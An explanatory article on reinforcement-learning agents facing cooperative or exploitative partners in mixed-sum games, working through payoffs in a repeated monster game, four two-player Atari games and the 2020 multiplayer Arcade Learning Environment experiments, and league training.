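# Playing with a partner who may cooperate or exploit: reinforcement-learning agents in mixed-sum games and how they are tested

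## Why an agent must be ready for both kinds of opponent

In a mixed-sum game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, so the total reward depends on how they play. For example, two people at an arcade machine are playing a mixed-sum game if they shoot at the same waves of aliens but each can also score at the other's expense. The aliens are a shared enemy, a computer-controlled threat that endangers all players and rewards whoever destroys it. Researchers use mixed-sum games to train and test software players. The software usually starts a match without knowing whether the other player will help or attack, and a strategy that works well with a helper can fail badly against an attacker.

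### Learning from reward, alone and with others

Most of these software players learn by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning that works by trial and error. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the basic loop. At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation, such as the current picture on a game screen, and picks an action, such as moving left or firing. The environment changes in response and gives the agent a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed, and its return is the total reward it collects in an episode, which is one complete run of the game. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it tries different actions and shifts its policy towards those that raise the return, though an untested action may turn out badly.

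In the multi-player version, each player has its own observations, actions and rewards, and the reward for an action depends on what the others do. The type of game depends on how the players' rewards are related. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. In a common-interest game, all players receive the same reward. For example, two players might each pick A or B, and both get 10 if their letters match and 0 if they don't.

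Mixed-sum games lie between these extremes. Albrecht and his co-authors call them "general-sum" games, though strictly speaking that term puts no restriction on the rewards. Their example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets a reward of −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives a milder example from football, where everyone in the team wants to win but each player would also like to be the one who scores.

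Mixed interests are far more common than pure conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) counts 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, and the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Adding a third player typically gives some pair a reason to team up, if only against the third. Yet research long focused on games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and two-player poker. The paper's citation analysis found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

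In a two-player zero-sum game, a good enough player doesn't need to know who the opponent is. Someone who picks rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, for example, will break even on average against anybody. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) contrasts this with common-interest and mixed-sum games, which often have a vast number of incompatible solutions. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for instance, provided that everyone chooses the same side.

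### Cooperative and exploitative opponents

"Opponent" here means the other player, whether it helps or harms the agent. A cooperative opponent raises the agent's reward as well as its own, at least while the agent does the same. An exploitative opponent raises its own reward by lowering the agent's. A reciprocator cooperates with those who cooperate and punishes those who do not, so whether it resembles a cooperative or an exploitative opponent depends partly on how the agent plays.

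The best response to an opponent is the policy that earns the highest return against it. In a mixed-sum game, the best response to a cooperative opponent can differ sharply from the best response to an exploitative one. In *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, Black, Terry and Santos (2020) concluded that a robust agent has to handle both aggressive and cooperative strategies to maximise its score in four Atari games with a shared enemy.

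### Ten rounds against a monster

Two players face a monster for ten rounds. In each round, both choose at the same time whether to fight the monster or attack the other player. The payoffs for one round are as follows, with the agent's reward first.

| | Opponent fights | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent fights** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, attacking always gives the agent a reward 1 higher than fighting does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten rounds, the opponent can react, so each choice can also affect the agent's later rewards.

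Suppose the opponent is either a reciprocator, who fights in round one and from then on copies the agent's previous move, or a constant attacker. The agent does not know which. We will consider three policies it might use.

Over ten rounds, an agent that always fights the monster earns 30 with the reciprocator, or 3 per round, and nothing with the constant attacker. An agent that always attacks earns 4 with the reciprocator in round one, but the reciprocator then attacks back, so each of the remaining nine rounds yields 1, for a total of 13. Against the constant attacker it earns 1 per round, or 10 in total. An agent that copies fights the monster in round one and then repeats its opponent's previous move. It earns 30 with the reciprocator because two copiers never stop fighting the monster. Against the constant attacker, it earns nothing in round one, then attacks and earns 1 in each of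 the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 9.

| Agent's policy | Return with the reciprocator | Return with the constant attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Always fight | 30 | 0 |
| Always attack | 13 | 10 |
| Copy | 30 | 9 |

Now let p be the probability that the opponent is the reciprocator. The expected returns are:

- always fight: 30p
- always attack: 13p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 3p
- copy: 30p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + 21p

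Always fighting beats always attacking only when 30p is greater than 10 + 3p, so p must exceed 10/27, or about 37%. Copying beats always attacking when 9 + 21p is greater than 10 + 3p, so p must exceed only 1/18, or about 5.6%. Copying also beats always fighting whenever p is below 1. When p is 1/2, always fighting earns 15, always attacking earns 11.5 and copying earns 19.5.

These thresholds come from two errors that an agent can make. It can attack an opponent who would have cooperated, which loses it 17 points of joint gains here (13 instead of 30). Or it can keep helping an opponent who attacks and exploits it, which loses it 10 points (0 instead of 10). The two fixed policies have the same expected loss when 17p = 10(1 − p), at p = 10/27. A copier loses only 1 point against the constant attacker, in the first round before it has seen a move, and nothing with the reciprocator.

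The cautious policy of always attacking guarantees at least 10 points against any opponent. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent that always attacks never lets the agent earn more than 1 point a round. But an agent that always attacks gives up 17 points against each reciprocator it meets.

The length of the match matters too. In a match of n rounds, copying beats always attacking when p, the chance that the partner is cooperative, exceeds 1/(2n − 2). That threshold is 1/2 for two rounds and 1/198 for a hundred. It falls because copying loses the same amount to an exploiter however long the match is, while its gain with a cooperative partner grows with every round.

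### Why training may prepare an agent for only one of them

An agent can learn only from the opponents it meets. A common method is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, so no one has to supply opponents. Self-play produced champion-level programs for backgammon and other competitive games.

In the monster game, self-play can settle on very different strategies. If both copies learn to attack in every round, each earns 10, and a copy that tried fighting would earn less, so neither has an incentive to change. This agent will earn 13 when it meets a reciprocator. If the copies instead learn to fight in every round, each earns 30 in training, but a constant attacker will then take 40 from either of them. This weakness doesn't show in the training score. Researchers call it exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain at the agent's expense by playing to take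 advantage of it.

Most earlier research on mixed-sum games relied on self-play or training in fixed groups, according to *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020).

The agent also cannot decide how to play by reasoning about the game alone. If both players know that round ten is the last, neither has anything to lose by attacking in it. Nothing done in round nine can then affect round ten, so both may as well attack in round nine too, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Two players who follow it earn 10 each, whereas two reciprocators would have earned 30 each. The conclusion is sound if the opponent reasons the same way, but the agent does not know whether it does.

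### The record of copying

Copying also does well outside this example. In the 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He recounts on his *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* that the simplest program entered, Tit for Tat, won the first one. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) reports 14 entries in the first tournament and 63 strategies in the second, which Tit for Tat also won. Axelrod thought it succeeded partly because it never defects first, retaliates, forgives, and does not try to outscore its opponent. The monster game illustrates the last property, since the copier scores 9 against the constant attacker's 13.

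Copying is not a complete solution. A blog post of October 2025 under the same title calls generalising from Axelrod's tournament a mistake, because there are roughly 2^(10^120) possible strategies and any tournament can only sample them. Copying also handles accidents badly, which the table above doesn't show. If one of two copiers attacks by accident, the other copies the attack, the first copies that one in turn, and they keep alternating attacks, averaging 2 points a round instead of 3.

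Even in the ten-round game, copying is not quite optimal. An agent can earn 31 against the reciprocator by fighting for nine rounds and attacking in the tenth, when no punishment can follow. Albrecht et al. call this an end-game effect. Axelrod guarded against it in his second tournament by using matches of different lengths, which the players did not know.

### What it costs to find out

If the opponent can only be a reciprocator or a constant attacker, the agent can tell which it faces after round one. Whatever the agent does in that round, the reciprocator fights and the attacker attacks. But the agent must choose its own first move before it has this information.

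An agent loses 1 point by fighting first if the opponent is the attacker, and 2 points by attacking first if the opponent is the reciprocator. In the second case, the agent earns 4 in round one. It then earns 0 in round two because it fights while the reciprocator retaliates, and 3 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 28 instead of 30. An agent that adapts after round one should therefore fight first if p, the probability of meeting a reciprocator, is above 1/3, and attack first if it is below. Either way, it does better than an agent that always attacks, as long as p is above zero.

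The agent's task gets harder when the opponent might always fight and never retaliate. As long as the agent fights, this opponent behaves exactly like a reciprocator. The agent can tell them apart only by attacking, which may spoil a good partnership.

Albrecht and his co-authors work through a case of this kind with the Prisoner's Dilemma, also over ten rounds. The opponent either always cooperates or plays "Grim", which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. An agent that thinks the two equally likely can expect a payoff of −9 if it cooperates first and −13.5 if it defects first. It should therefore cooperate rather than test which opponent it faces, because defecting risks nine rounds of punishment. If the agent gives the unconditional cooperator a probability of 0.8, the expected payoffs become −5.8 and −5.4, so it should defect first. When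 two agents both hold that belief, both defect in the first round, although each was sure that the other would start by cooperating.

How much an agent can lose by running such a test depends on how forgiving the opponent is. Suppose the agent in the monster game attacks in round one, then fights in round two and watches the reply. If the opponent is the unconditional fighter, which never retaliates, the agent can attack for the remaining eight rounds and finish with 39. If the opponent is the reciprocator, the agent finishes with 28, as before. Fighting throughout would have earned 30 against either, so the test raises the agent's expected score when the chance of meeting the unconditional fighter is above 2/11. If Grim replaces the reciprocator, a failed test leaves the agent with 12, so the chance has to be above 2/3.

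### Helping a cooperative opponent or taking advantage of it

An opponent who always fights is the most cooperative kind, and the agent's best response is to attack in every round, which earns it 40 points. That is 10 more than it would earn by fighting alongside the opponent. The opponent earns nothing instead of 30, so the two players' combined reward falls from 60 to 40.

Handling a cooperative opponent can therefore mean cooperating with it or exploiting it. Against a reciprocator, both aims lead to nearly the same behaviour, because retaliation makes exploitation unprofitable except in the last round. If the opponent does not retaliate, they lead to completely different behaviour, and the agent earns a higher return by exploiting it. The Axelrod documentation, which accompanies a software library of these strategies, describes an early example called Tester, which David Gladstein entered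 in the second tournament. Tester defects in the first round to see how the opponent responds. If the opponent ever defects, Tester cooperates as an apology and then plays Tit for Tat.

Agents can learn to exploit others on their own, and an agent that adapts to its opponent can itself be exploited. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to infer its opponent's type from play and respond in its own best interest. A new agent trained against it learned to steer its responses and took the larger share of the reward.

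Which meaning applies depends on what the researcher measures. The advice from Black and colleagues concerns an agent's own score, and by that standard 40 points from a defenceless partner is better than 30 points earned together. A researcher who wants agents that are safe partners for people would also have to count the partner's reward.

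## Four Atari games with a shared enemy

Researchers have tested reinforcement-learning agents on Atari games since 2013, when the Arcade Learning Environment appeared. This software library lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It supported only one player until 2020, when Black and colleagues added support for 18 multiplayer cartridges. A few of the cartridges hold several quite different games, so there are 24 games in total.

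Most of the 24 games are pure contests, such as boxing, tennis and checkers. Black and colleagues classed four others as "mixed-sum survival": Joust, Wizard of Wor, Space Invaders and Mario Bros. In each, the players' shared enemy is monsters that arrive in waves. The monsters are the main source of both points and danger, but each player can also profit when the other is harmed.

The four games are commercial Atari games with their original incentives, and none was designed to test cooperation. Black and colleagues chose Joust because it was famous. The other three were among 14 games that they picked as indiscriminately as possible from those the library already ran. They based their claim on the games' rules when they wrote that a robust agent must handle both aggressive and cooperative opponents, and they did not run matches against opponents of each type. Readers have to work out from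 the scoring how strong the temptation to do harm is and whether it changes the best response.

The Farama Foundation documents that scoring. It maintains PettingZoo, a Python library that includes the four games, and its *Release Notes* list a new version as recently as April 2026.

### Joust and Wizard of Wor: attacking the other player

In Joust, each player steers a flying knight. A knight scores when it hits an enemy from above and loses a life when it is the lower of the two. The same rule applies between the two players, according to the Farama Foundation's *Joust* documentation. A player can expect about 3,000 points per wave, but the documentation gives no separate value for hitting the other player.

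In Joust, two players can help each other by dividing up the enemies, since an enemy that one player removes can no longer drop on the other. A player that attacks its partner gives up this help and also risks losing a life, because it has to get above its partner and may misjudge the height.

The point values are clearer in Wizard of Wor, where the players shoot at monsters and can also shoot each other. According to the Farama Foundation's *Wizard of Wor* documentation, a monster is worth 200 to 2,500 points, depending on its type, and a hit on the other player is worth 1,000. A player who is shot loses a life, and the game ends when both players have lost three. Clearing a level helps both players because it gives them more chances to score.

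Shooting the partner therefore earns as many points as shooting five of the lowest-scoring monsters. An attacker can do it three times, for 3,000 points in all, and then plays on alone. The players have separate lives, so this doesn't directly shorten the attacker's own game, but the attacker loses the partner's help and may get shot in return.

Suppose the victim answers every hit with one of its own. The attacker then gains 1,000 points and loses a life, so the attack is worthwhile only if the attacker expects to earn less than 1,000 points with that life. A skilled player should hold back against such an opponent, but a player who is about to lose the life to a monster anyway has little reason to hold back. The threat of retaliation is believable because the victim earns 1,000 points by shooting back. It fails only when a shot takes the victim's third and last life, because the victim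 can no longer shoot back.

Shooting the other player in Wizard of Wor doesn't necessarily lower the players' combined score. It adds 1,000 points to the total, whereas the documentation lists no points for anyone when a monster kills a player. Two weak players could therefore score more between them by shooting each other than by waiting for the monsters to kill them.

### Mario Bros: taking the other player's reward

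In Mario Bros, the players clear pests from a set of floors. A player hits the floor from below to flip a pest onto its back, then climbs up and kicks it away. Players score only for the kick, which earns 800 points according to the Farama Foundation's *Mario Bros* documentation, and they can kick a pest that another player flipped.

This makes teamwork useful. One player can stay below and flip the pests while the other waits above to kick them, which saves a climb each time. The manual for Nintendo's version of the game, reproduced in Super Luigi Bros' *Mario Bros (NES)*, recommends this approach to players who want a high score.

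It also makes theft easy. Suppose one player flips ten pests. If the two players take turns kicking them, each earns 4,000 points. If the other player makes all ten kicks, it earns 8,000 and the one that flipped them earns nothing. The combined reward is 8,000 either way, so the theft only moves points from one player to the other. The pair earns less later if the victim stops flipping pests, or if both players stand upstairs waiting for the other to do the work.

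Players lose lives by running into an active pest or a fireball, and when one player runs out, the other keeps playing. Theft affects lives indirectly. A player can gain a new life after earning 20,000 points, which is 25 kicks, so someone whose kicks keep getting stolen also falls behind on lives.

The Nintendo manual describes harsher tricks. A player can punch the floor under a fallen pest as the opponent walks up to kick it, so that the pest gets up again and kills the opponent. A player can also knock the opponent into a pest. The documentation for the Atari version mentions only stealing.

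The best response in Mario Bros depends on the partner. If the partner takes turns, an agent should flip pests that the partner is well placed to kick, but if the partner steals, the agent should flip only the pests that it can reach first.

### Space Invaders: profiting when the aliens hit the other player

Atari's home version of Space Invaders went on sale in March 1980. Its programmer, Rick Maurer, fitted 112 variations onto the cartridge, according to Atari Archive's *Space Invaders March 1980*. In the two-player variation that researchers use, each player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen and fires at 36 aliens, which drop bombs.

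The aliens stand in six rows of six. Each alien is worth 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 points, depending on its row, so a complete set is worth 630 points. Arcade History's *Space Invaders [Model CX2632]* lists these values and the rules for each variation. A command ship that crosses the top of the screen is worth 100 points. When the players clear a set, a new one appears, starting closer to the ground each time, down to a fixed limit.

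Whenever the aliens hit one player, the other gets 200 points. The players share three lives, and the game ends when they have lost all three or when the aliens reach the ground.

In *Space Invaders*, a player can help its partner by shooting the aliens that threaten both ships. Harming the partner is less straightforward than in *Wizard of Wor*, because a player earns the bonus when the aliens hit the other player. The Farama Foundation's documentation mentions sabotage as a possible strategy but doesn't explain how to do it. One plausible way is to shoot the aliens above one's own ship and leave those above the partner's. In a variation where the players take turns to fire, a player can also delay its shot for a while, although control eventually passes to the other player.

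The same cartridge includes games with no conflict of interest. In games 65 to 112, the two players operate a single cannon and share one score. In one version, one player moves the cannon and the other fires it. Black and colleagues list modes 33 to 64 for Space Invaders, which are the games where the players compete.

### When sabotage pays in Space Invaders

The 200-point bonus is worth as much as shooting 40 aliens from the lowest-scoring row or about 7 from the highest, and the agent can get it without shooting any. But each hit also uses up one of the three shared lives, so the agent loses the points it could have earned with that life.

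A simple model for comparing these assumes that the agent can arrange a hit on its partner immediately and without any loss to itself, and that, without sabotage, the aliens hit each player equally often. Let m be the average number of points the agent earns from aliens between one hit and the next.

If the agent doesn't use a life for sabotage, it earns m points from aliens before the next hit. Half the time, that hit lands on the partner and gives the agent 200 points, so it adds 100 on average. Such a life is therefore worth m + 100 points to the agent, while a life used for sabotage is worth 200, so sabotage earns more only when m is below 100.

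The table shows what the agent earns over a three-life game if it never sabotages its partner and if it sabotages its partner three times at the start.

| Alien points per life (m) | Return without sabotage | Return with three sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 450 | 600 |
| 100 | 600 | 600 |
| 200 | 900 | 600 |
| 315 | 1,245 | 600 |

The last row describes two players who clear one full set per life and share its 630 points equally. The agent loses 215 points each time it sabotages the other player. Sabotage breaks even when each player earns 100 points per life, or 200 for the pair, which is just under a third of a set. So in this model, sabotage benefits only players who usually lose a life before clearing a third of the screen. Atari Archive's review describes lasting beyond a few waves as difficult, which suggests that an ordinary person playing alone clears very roughly one set per life.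 Two players who did as well would lose points by sabotaging each other.

The victim does worse at every value of m. Without sabotage it would earn the same as the agent, but if it is hit three times immediately, it earns nothing. The combined reward falls too. Three hits add 600 points in bonuses whether or not sabotage caused them, so sabotage changes only who gets the bonuses and how many aliens the pair shoots before the game ends.

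The break-even point also depends on who will probably take the next hit. If q is the chance that the partner takes it, leaving a life alone is worth m + 200q, and sabotage is the better choice when m is below 200(1 − q). If a clumsy partner takes three quarters of the hits, the break-even point falls to 50, because the agent will probably get the bonus anyway. If the partner is a skilled saboteur, q approaches zero and the break-even point approaches 200.

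For an agent with an m of 150, a life left alone is worth 250 points against a cooperative opponent, so the agent should not sabotage. Against an opponent who ensures that every hit falls on the agent, the same life is worth at most 150, and the agent should take the 200 points before the opponent does. This supports the claim by Black and colleagues, at least for players of middling skill. For a much better player, avoiding sabotage is better by a wide margin when the partner cooperates, but even that player may need to strike first if a saboteur would otherwise end the game quickly.

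Sabotage becomes more attractive near the end of a game. If the aliens are about to land, the remaining lives no longer matter, and a hit on the partner brings 200 points with no downside. The same is true just before a time limit, which PettingZoo sets at 100,000 frames by default. Round ten of the monster game has the same problem, because the other player can no longer retaliate.

Researchers can also change the temptation to sabotage through the game's options, which can make the bombs fall faster or zigzag, or make the aliens invisible. Each option should lower m, because the players lose lives sooner or hit fewer aliens, and so bring the game closer to the point where sabotage is worthwhile.

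The model leaves out the effort that sabotage takes. An agent that spends time steering bombs towards its partner shoots fewer aliens, and the sabotage may fail, so the true threshold is probably lower than 100 against an ordinary partner.

### What the victim can detect and how it can respond

An agent normally sees the same screen as a human player and receives only its own reward. The documented rules don't subtract points for losing a life in any of the four games, so the reward doesn't directly show that someone has harmed the agent. The agent only earns less afterwards. To respond to the opponent, it has to learn what happened from the screen.

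A direct attack is the easiest to detect. In Joust, the two knights collide and one loses a life. In Wizard of Wor, the bullet comes from the other player, although a shot meant for a monster might hit a partner by mistake. The victim can attack back as soon as it returns to play, and scores if it succeeds.

The Atari console could not always draw every moving object in every frame, so the knights in Joust sometimes appear only in every second frame and objects in Wizard of Wor only in every third. The Farama Foundation's *Atari* documentation recommends merging each frame with the one before it. An object drawn every third frame can still be missing from the merged picture, but the recommended set-up also gives the agent its last four pictures together.

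Theft in Mario Bros is just as visible, but it looks the same as teamwork, because in both cases one player flips the pest and the other kicks it. A player can tell them apart only over several kills. If fair partners were equally likely to make each kick, the other player would make all of the first five only one time in 32, so a victim could become suspicious fairly quickly. By then it would have lost about 2,000 points compared with an equal share. It would lose little by no longer flipping pests within the other player's reach, and it could start again if the other player began to share.

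Sabotage is hardest to detect in Space Invaders because the aliens hit players anyway. The 200 points aren't evidence either, since the other player gets them even if it did nothing to cause the hit. Suppose the agent thinks the other player is equally likely to be a saboteur, who makes every hit fall on the agent, or an honest partner, with whom each hit is equally likely to fall on either player. The agent should put the probability of sabotage at 2/3 after taking the first hit and 4/5 after taking the second. There is then still a one in five chance that the other player is honest, and the agent has only one life left.

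The agent also has no good way to punish a saboteur at that stage. If it gets the opponent hit, it gains 200 points and the game ends. The shared lives that discourage sabotage between skilled players also give a reciprocator very little time to see what the opponent does, retaliate and return to cooperation. Repeated games with the same opponent would help. With an honest partner, the agent would take all three hits in one game out of eight, but would do so in two consecutive games only one time in 64.

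### Two contrasting games: Warlords and cooperative Entombed

Black and colleagues excluded two other games from the class, although both involve some cooperation. In one of them, Warlords, four players each defend a fortress from a ball and knock it towards the others. A player gets −1 when its fortress falls, and the last one standing gets +1, according to the Farama Foundation's *Warlords* documentation. The rewards in a completed game therefore always add up to −2, so the four players cannot all gain by working together.

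Some players can still gain at the expense of the rest. Black and colleagues give the example of several players attacking whoever is strongest, so that this player won't have a large advantage in the final duel. Such an alliance can last only until two players are left. In Space Invaders, by contrast, two players can keep cooperating until the game ends.

Entombed, in its cooperative mode, has almost the opposite incentives. Two players move down through a maze that keeps generating new passages, and both get a point for each section they pass. They can use power-ups to break through walls, and each break opens a gap on both halves of the screen, according to the Farama Foundation's *Emtombed* [sic] documentation. The players do best on opposite sides of the maze because a power-up can appear on either side. A partner might still play badly, but it gains nothing by making the agent fail.

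### Points on the screen and rewards in training

When Black and colleagues trained agents on their games, they clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so an agent's reward could differ from the points on the screen. Clipping is a common way to keep games with very different scores on the same scale, but it also changes the agents' incentives.

After clipping, a 5-point alien in Space Invaders and the 200-point bonus both count as 1, so the earlier calculation has to use the number of aliens the agent shoots instead of their points. With an ordinary partner, sabotage benefits the agent only if it shoots fewer than half an alien per life, so even a poor player has almost no reason to try it.

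Clipping the rewards makes shooting the partner in Wizard of Wor worth the same as shooting any monster, including one worth 200 points. Without clipping, the partner is worth five times as much as the lowest-scoring monsters, but less than the 2,500-point monster. Clipping doesn't affect theft in Mario Bros, because a kick still earns one player the full reward and the other nothing. Black and colleagues clipped the rewards only during training, so their agents were scored under different incentives from the ones they learned under.

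## What happened when agents were trained on these games

In 2020, Black and colleagues trained an agent on each of their 24 games and then matched it against a player that chose its actions at random. Some agents learned sensible tactics. In Boxing, the agent backed away from punches and pushed its opponent against the wall. But in Joust and Wizard of Wor, the trained agent scored significantly worse than a random player did in its place.

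Black and colleagues blamed the players' mixed interests. Details of the training and the test could also have contributed.

### How Ape-X DQN learns

The agents were trained with Ape-X DQN, a method that *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced for single-player games. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates the value of each possible action. This value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to explore.

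Ape-X splits the work between many actors, which play the game, and one learner, which improves the network:

1. Each actor plays its own copy of the game, using a recent copy of the network, and records what it saw, what it did and what reward followed.
2. The actor calculates how far the network's estimate was from what then happened. It sends the record to a shared memory, with this error as its priority.
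3. The learner draws records from the memory, favouring those with large errors, and adjusts the network to make the errors smaller.
4. The actors regularly fetch the updated network.

With the settings that Black and colleagues used, the target for each estimate is

G = r₁ + 0.99r₂ + 0.99²r₃ + 0.99³V

where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the next three rewards and V is the estimated value of the best action after that. If q is the network's current estimate, the learner reduces ½(G − q)². Suppose the agent shoots an alien on the second step for a reward of 1, and V is 5. Then G is about 5.84. If q was 4, the estimate was too low by 1.84, and the learner raises it.

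Horgan and colleagues ran 360 actors for five days per game, and their agent's median score across 57 Atari games was 434% of a human player's. Black and colleagues ran only 64 copies of each game at once, with a memory of 80,000 records instead of about 2 million, so their results don't show what the method could do at full scale.

The memory also causes a problem in two-player games, because old records show how the other player behaved before it learned to behave differently. In a single-player game, old records stay accurate because the monsters follow the same rules throughout training. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, 2021) gives this kind of change in other agents' behaviour as a reason why single-agent methods struggle to settle on a good policy when several agents learn at once.

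### One network for both players

Black and colleagues used self-play, with the same network controlling both players. The network's input was the last four greyscale images, each 84 by 84 pixels, plus an extra layer indicating which player it was controlling. It chose an action every fourth frame. A quarter of the time, the game repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, which stopped the agent from relying on a memorised sequence of moves.

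Each player still received its own reward, so the network was not learning to maximise the pair's total. But both players changed together, so if the network learned that shooting the other player earned more reward, both started shooting. The agent never met a player who behaved differently, such as one who kept fighting monsters after being attacked or one who attacked only after being attacked.

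### Does the authors' explanation fit?

Black and colleagues tested the trained network as the first player against a random second player and measured its total reward. For comparison, they measured what a random player earned in the same position. They chose an opponent the agent hadn't trained with to see how well self-play prepared it for unfamiliar players. They plot the scores but don't give the numbers or say how many times they repeated the training.

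They suggest that in Joust and Wizard of Wor, both copies of the agent concentrated on fighting each other, then became cautious and so earned less overall. This fits the pattern of failures, because these are the two games in which a player scores by hitting the other directly. An agent that mostly keeps out of danger will also destroy few monsters, while a random player sometimes hits one by luck.

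However, aggression alone can't explain the low scores. A random player is an easy target, and in Wizard of Wor an agent could earn 3,000 points by shooting it three times. An agent that had learned to hunt its opponent should have done well in this test. The explanation holds only if the agents had become too cautious to attack even a weak opponent.

Black and colleagues could have checked this by counting how often the trained copies hit each other, or by training new agents without any reward for those hits, but they don't report doing either.

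Flickering objects may also have contributed to the failures in Joust and Wizard of Wor, the two games in which training failed, though this is conjecture. The published preprocessing steps don't include merging neighbouring frames, the recommended remedy for flicker. An agent that sees every fourth frame sees only even-numbered or only odd-numbered frames, so in Joust it could miss a flickering knight in all four of its input frames. In Wizard of Wor, where the flicker follows a three-frame cycle, four input frames would show each object at least once but might not show how it was moving.

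*Multi-Agent Arcade Learning Environment*, a project page by one of the developers, describes these runs as a first attempt. The team found the training software needlessly complicated and switched to a library they considered more reliable. Jordan Terry, a co-author of the 2020 paper, returned to the games in a 2023 doctoral dissertation, which lists settings for two other algorithms, Rainbow DQN and PPO, and adds benchmarks against built-in opponents.

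### What a random opponent can measure

A random player is neither cooperative nor exploitative. It doesn't reward help or punish attacks, so an agent gains nothing by treating it well. Testing an agent against one therefore doesn't measure whether the agent can handle both aggressive and cooperative opponents, an ability Black and colleagues say a robust agent needs.

The monster game from the first section shows how misleading such a test can be. Suppose the opponent fights the monster or attacks the agent with equal probability in each of the ten rounds. The table compares the agent's expected return against this opponent with its return against the two earlier ones.

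| Agent's policy | With the reciprocator | With the constant attacker | With a random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fight | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Always attack | 13 | 10 | 25 |
| Copy | 30 | 9 | 19.5 |
| Random | 21.5 | 5 | 20 |

Against a random opponent, always attacking is the best policy, and copying does slightly worse than playing at random. A researcher who relied on these results would choose the wrong agent, because copying earns more than twice as much as always attacking when the partner reciprocates, and only 1 point less when the partner always attacks.

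The Atari games differ in that an agent can also score by shooting monsters well, whatever the other player does, so a result below random in Joust or Wizard of Wor is still a sign that training went wrong. But it doesn't show whether the agent would fail with a helpful partner, an attacker or both. Researchers would need to test the agent with each kind of partner, as the later test suite Melting Pot does.

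### Clipped rewards change the game

Black and colleagues clipped rewards in training but not in the test, which may have affected both what the agents learned and how they scored. They did not check whether it did, so this is an inference from the published settings and the games' scoring rules.

In Space Invaders, reward clipping makes the 200-point bonus worth no more than a 5-point alien, so an agent has little reason to learn sabotage. Its training partner is a copy of itself and has equally little reason, so the agent also gets little practice against a saboteur.

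In Wizard of Wor, reward clipping makes it less likely that fighting between partners caused the failure. The agent earns no more for hitting its partner than for hitting a monster, and it can hit its partner only three times, while each new level brings more monsters.

Clipping could also produce a poor test score without any fighting. An agent that shoots ten 200-point monsters earns a reward of 10 in training and 2,000 points in the test. A random player that hits one 2,500-point monster scores more. The agent had no reason in training to prefer the more valuable monster, because both kinds gave it a reward of 1.

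Lee and colleagues observed no significant effect of clipping on learning when they trained agents on Pong, where each point is already worth 1 or −1, and on a version of Space Invaders without the 200-point bonus. Their result therefore doesn't show whether clipping affects how agents treat each other when one can gain reward by harming another.

### League training as a remedy

Black and colleagues think training on these games will probably require a league, in which an agent learns by playing many different opponents. They took the idea from AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that in 2019 was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players of the strategy game StarCraft II.

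A league addresses a weakness of self-play, which can go round in circles. Strategy A may beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can keep moving from one to the next without becoming stronger overall. AlphaStar's league therefore kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three types of learning agent:

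- **Main agents** are the ones the designers want to use in the end. They play against themselves and against past members of the league, and they meet an opponent more often if it beats them more often.
- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents and learn to take advantage of their weaknesses.
- **League exploiters** play against past members of the whole league and look for weaknesses that many of them share.

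The designers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would find new weaknesses. Over 44 days, the 12 learning agents added almost 900 frozen players to the league. In a smaller experiment, main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. On this scale, a player rated 1824 should beat one rated 1540 about five times in six.

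A league could help in Joust and Wizard of Wor by also training the agent against styles of play other than its current one. If a main agent kept helping an opponent that attacked it, an exploiter would probably discover this, and the main agent would have to learn a defence.

But a league built for StarCraft doesn't by itself supply cooperative opponents, because StarCraft is a zero-sum game and every member trains to beat its opponent. The theory behind the league also depends on the game being zero-sum. Vinyals and colleagues point out that in two-player zero-sum games, repeatedly learning the best response to an even mixture of all past policies leads to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. That guarantee doesn't hold in mixed-sum games in general, where even an equilibrium can be a poor outcome, as when both players attack in every round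 of the monster game.

Suppose the monster game had a league in which the player with more points wins, and an exploiter faces a copier. If the exploiter attacks in every round, it wins by 13 points to 9. If it fights the monster for nine rounds and attacks in the last, it wins by 31 to 27. The margin is 4 points either way, so an exploiter trained only to win has no reason to prefer the second policy, even though the second gives both players far more points.

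The way AlphaStar's main agents choose opponents makes the problem worse. A cooperative partner that always fights the monster never outscores a main agent, so the main agent would rarely meet it in training.

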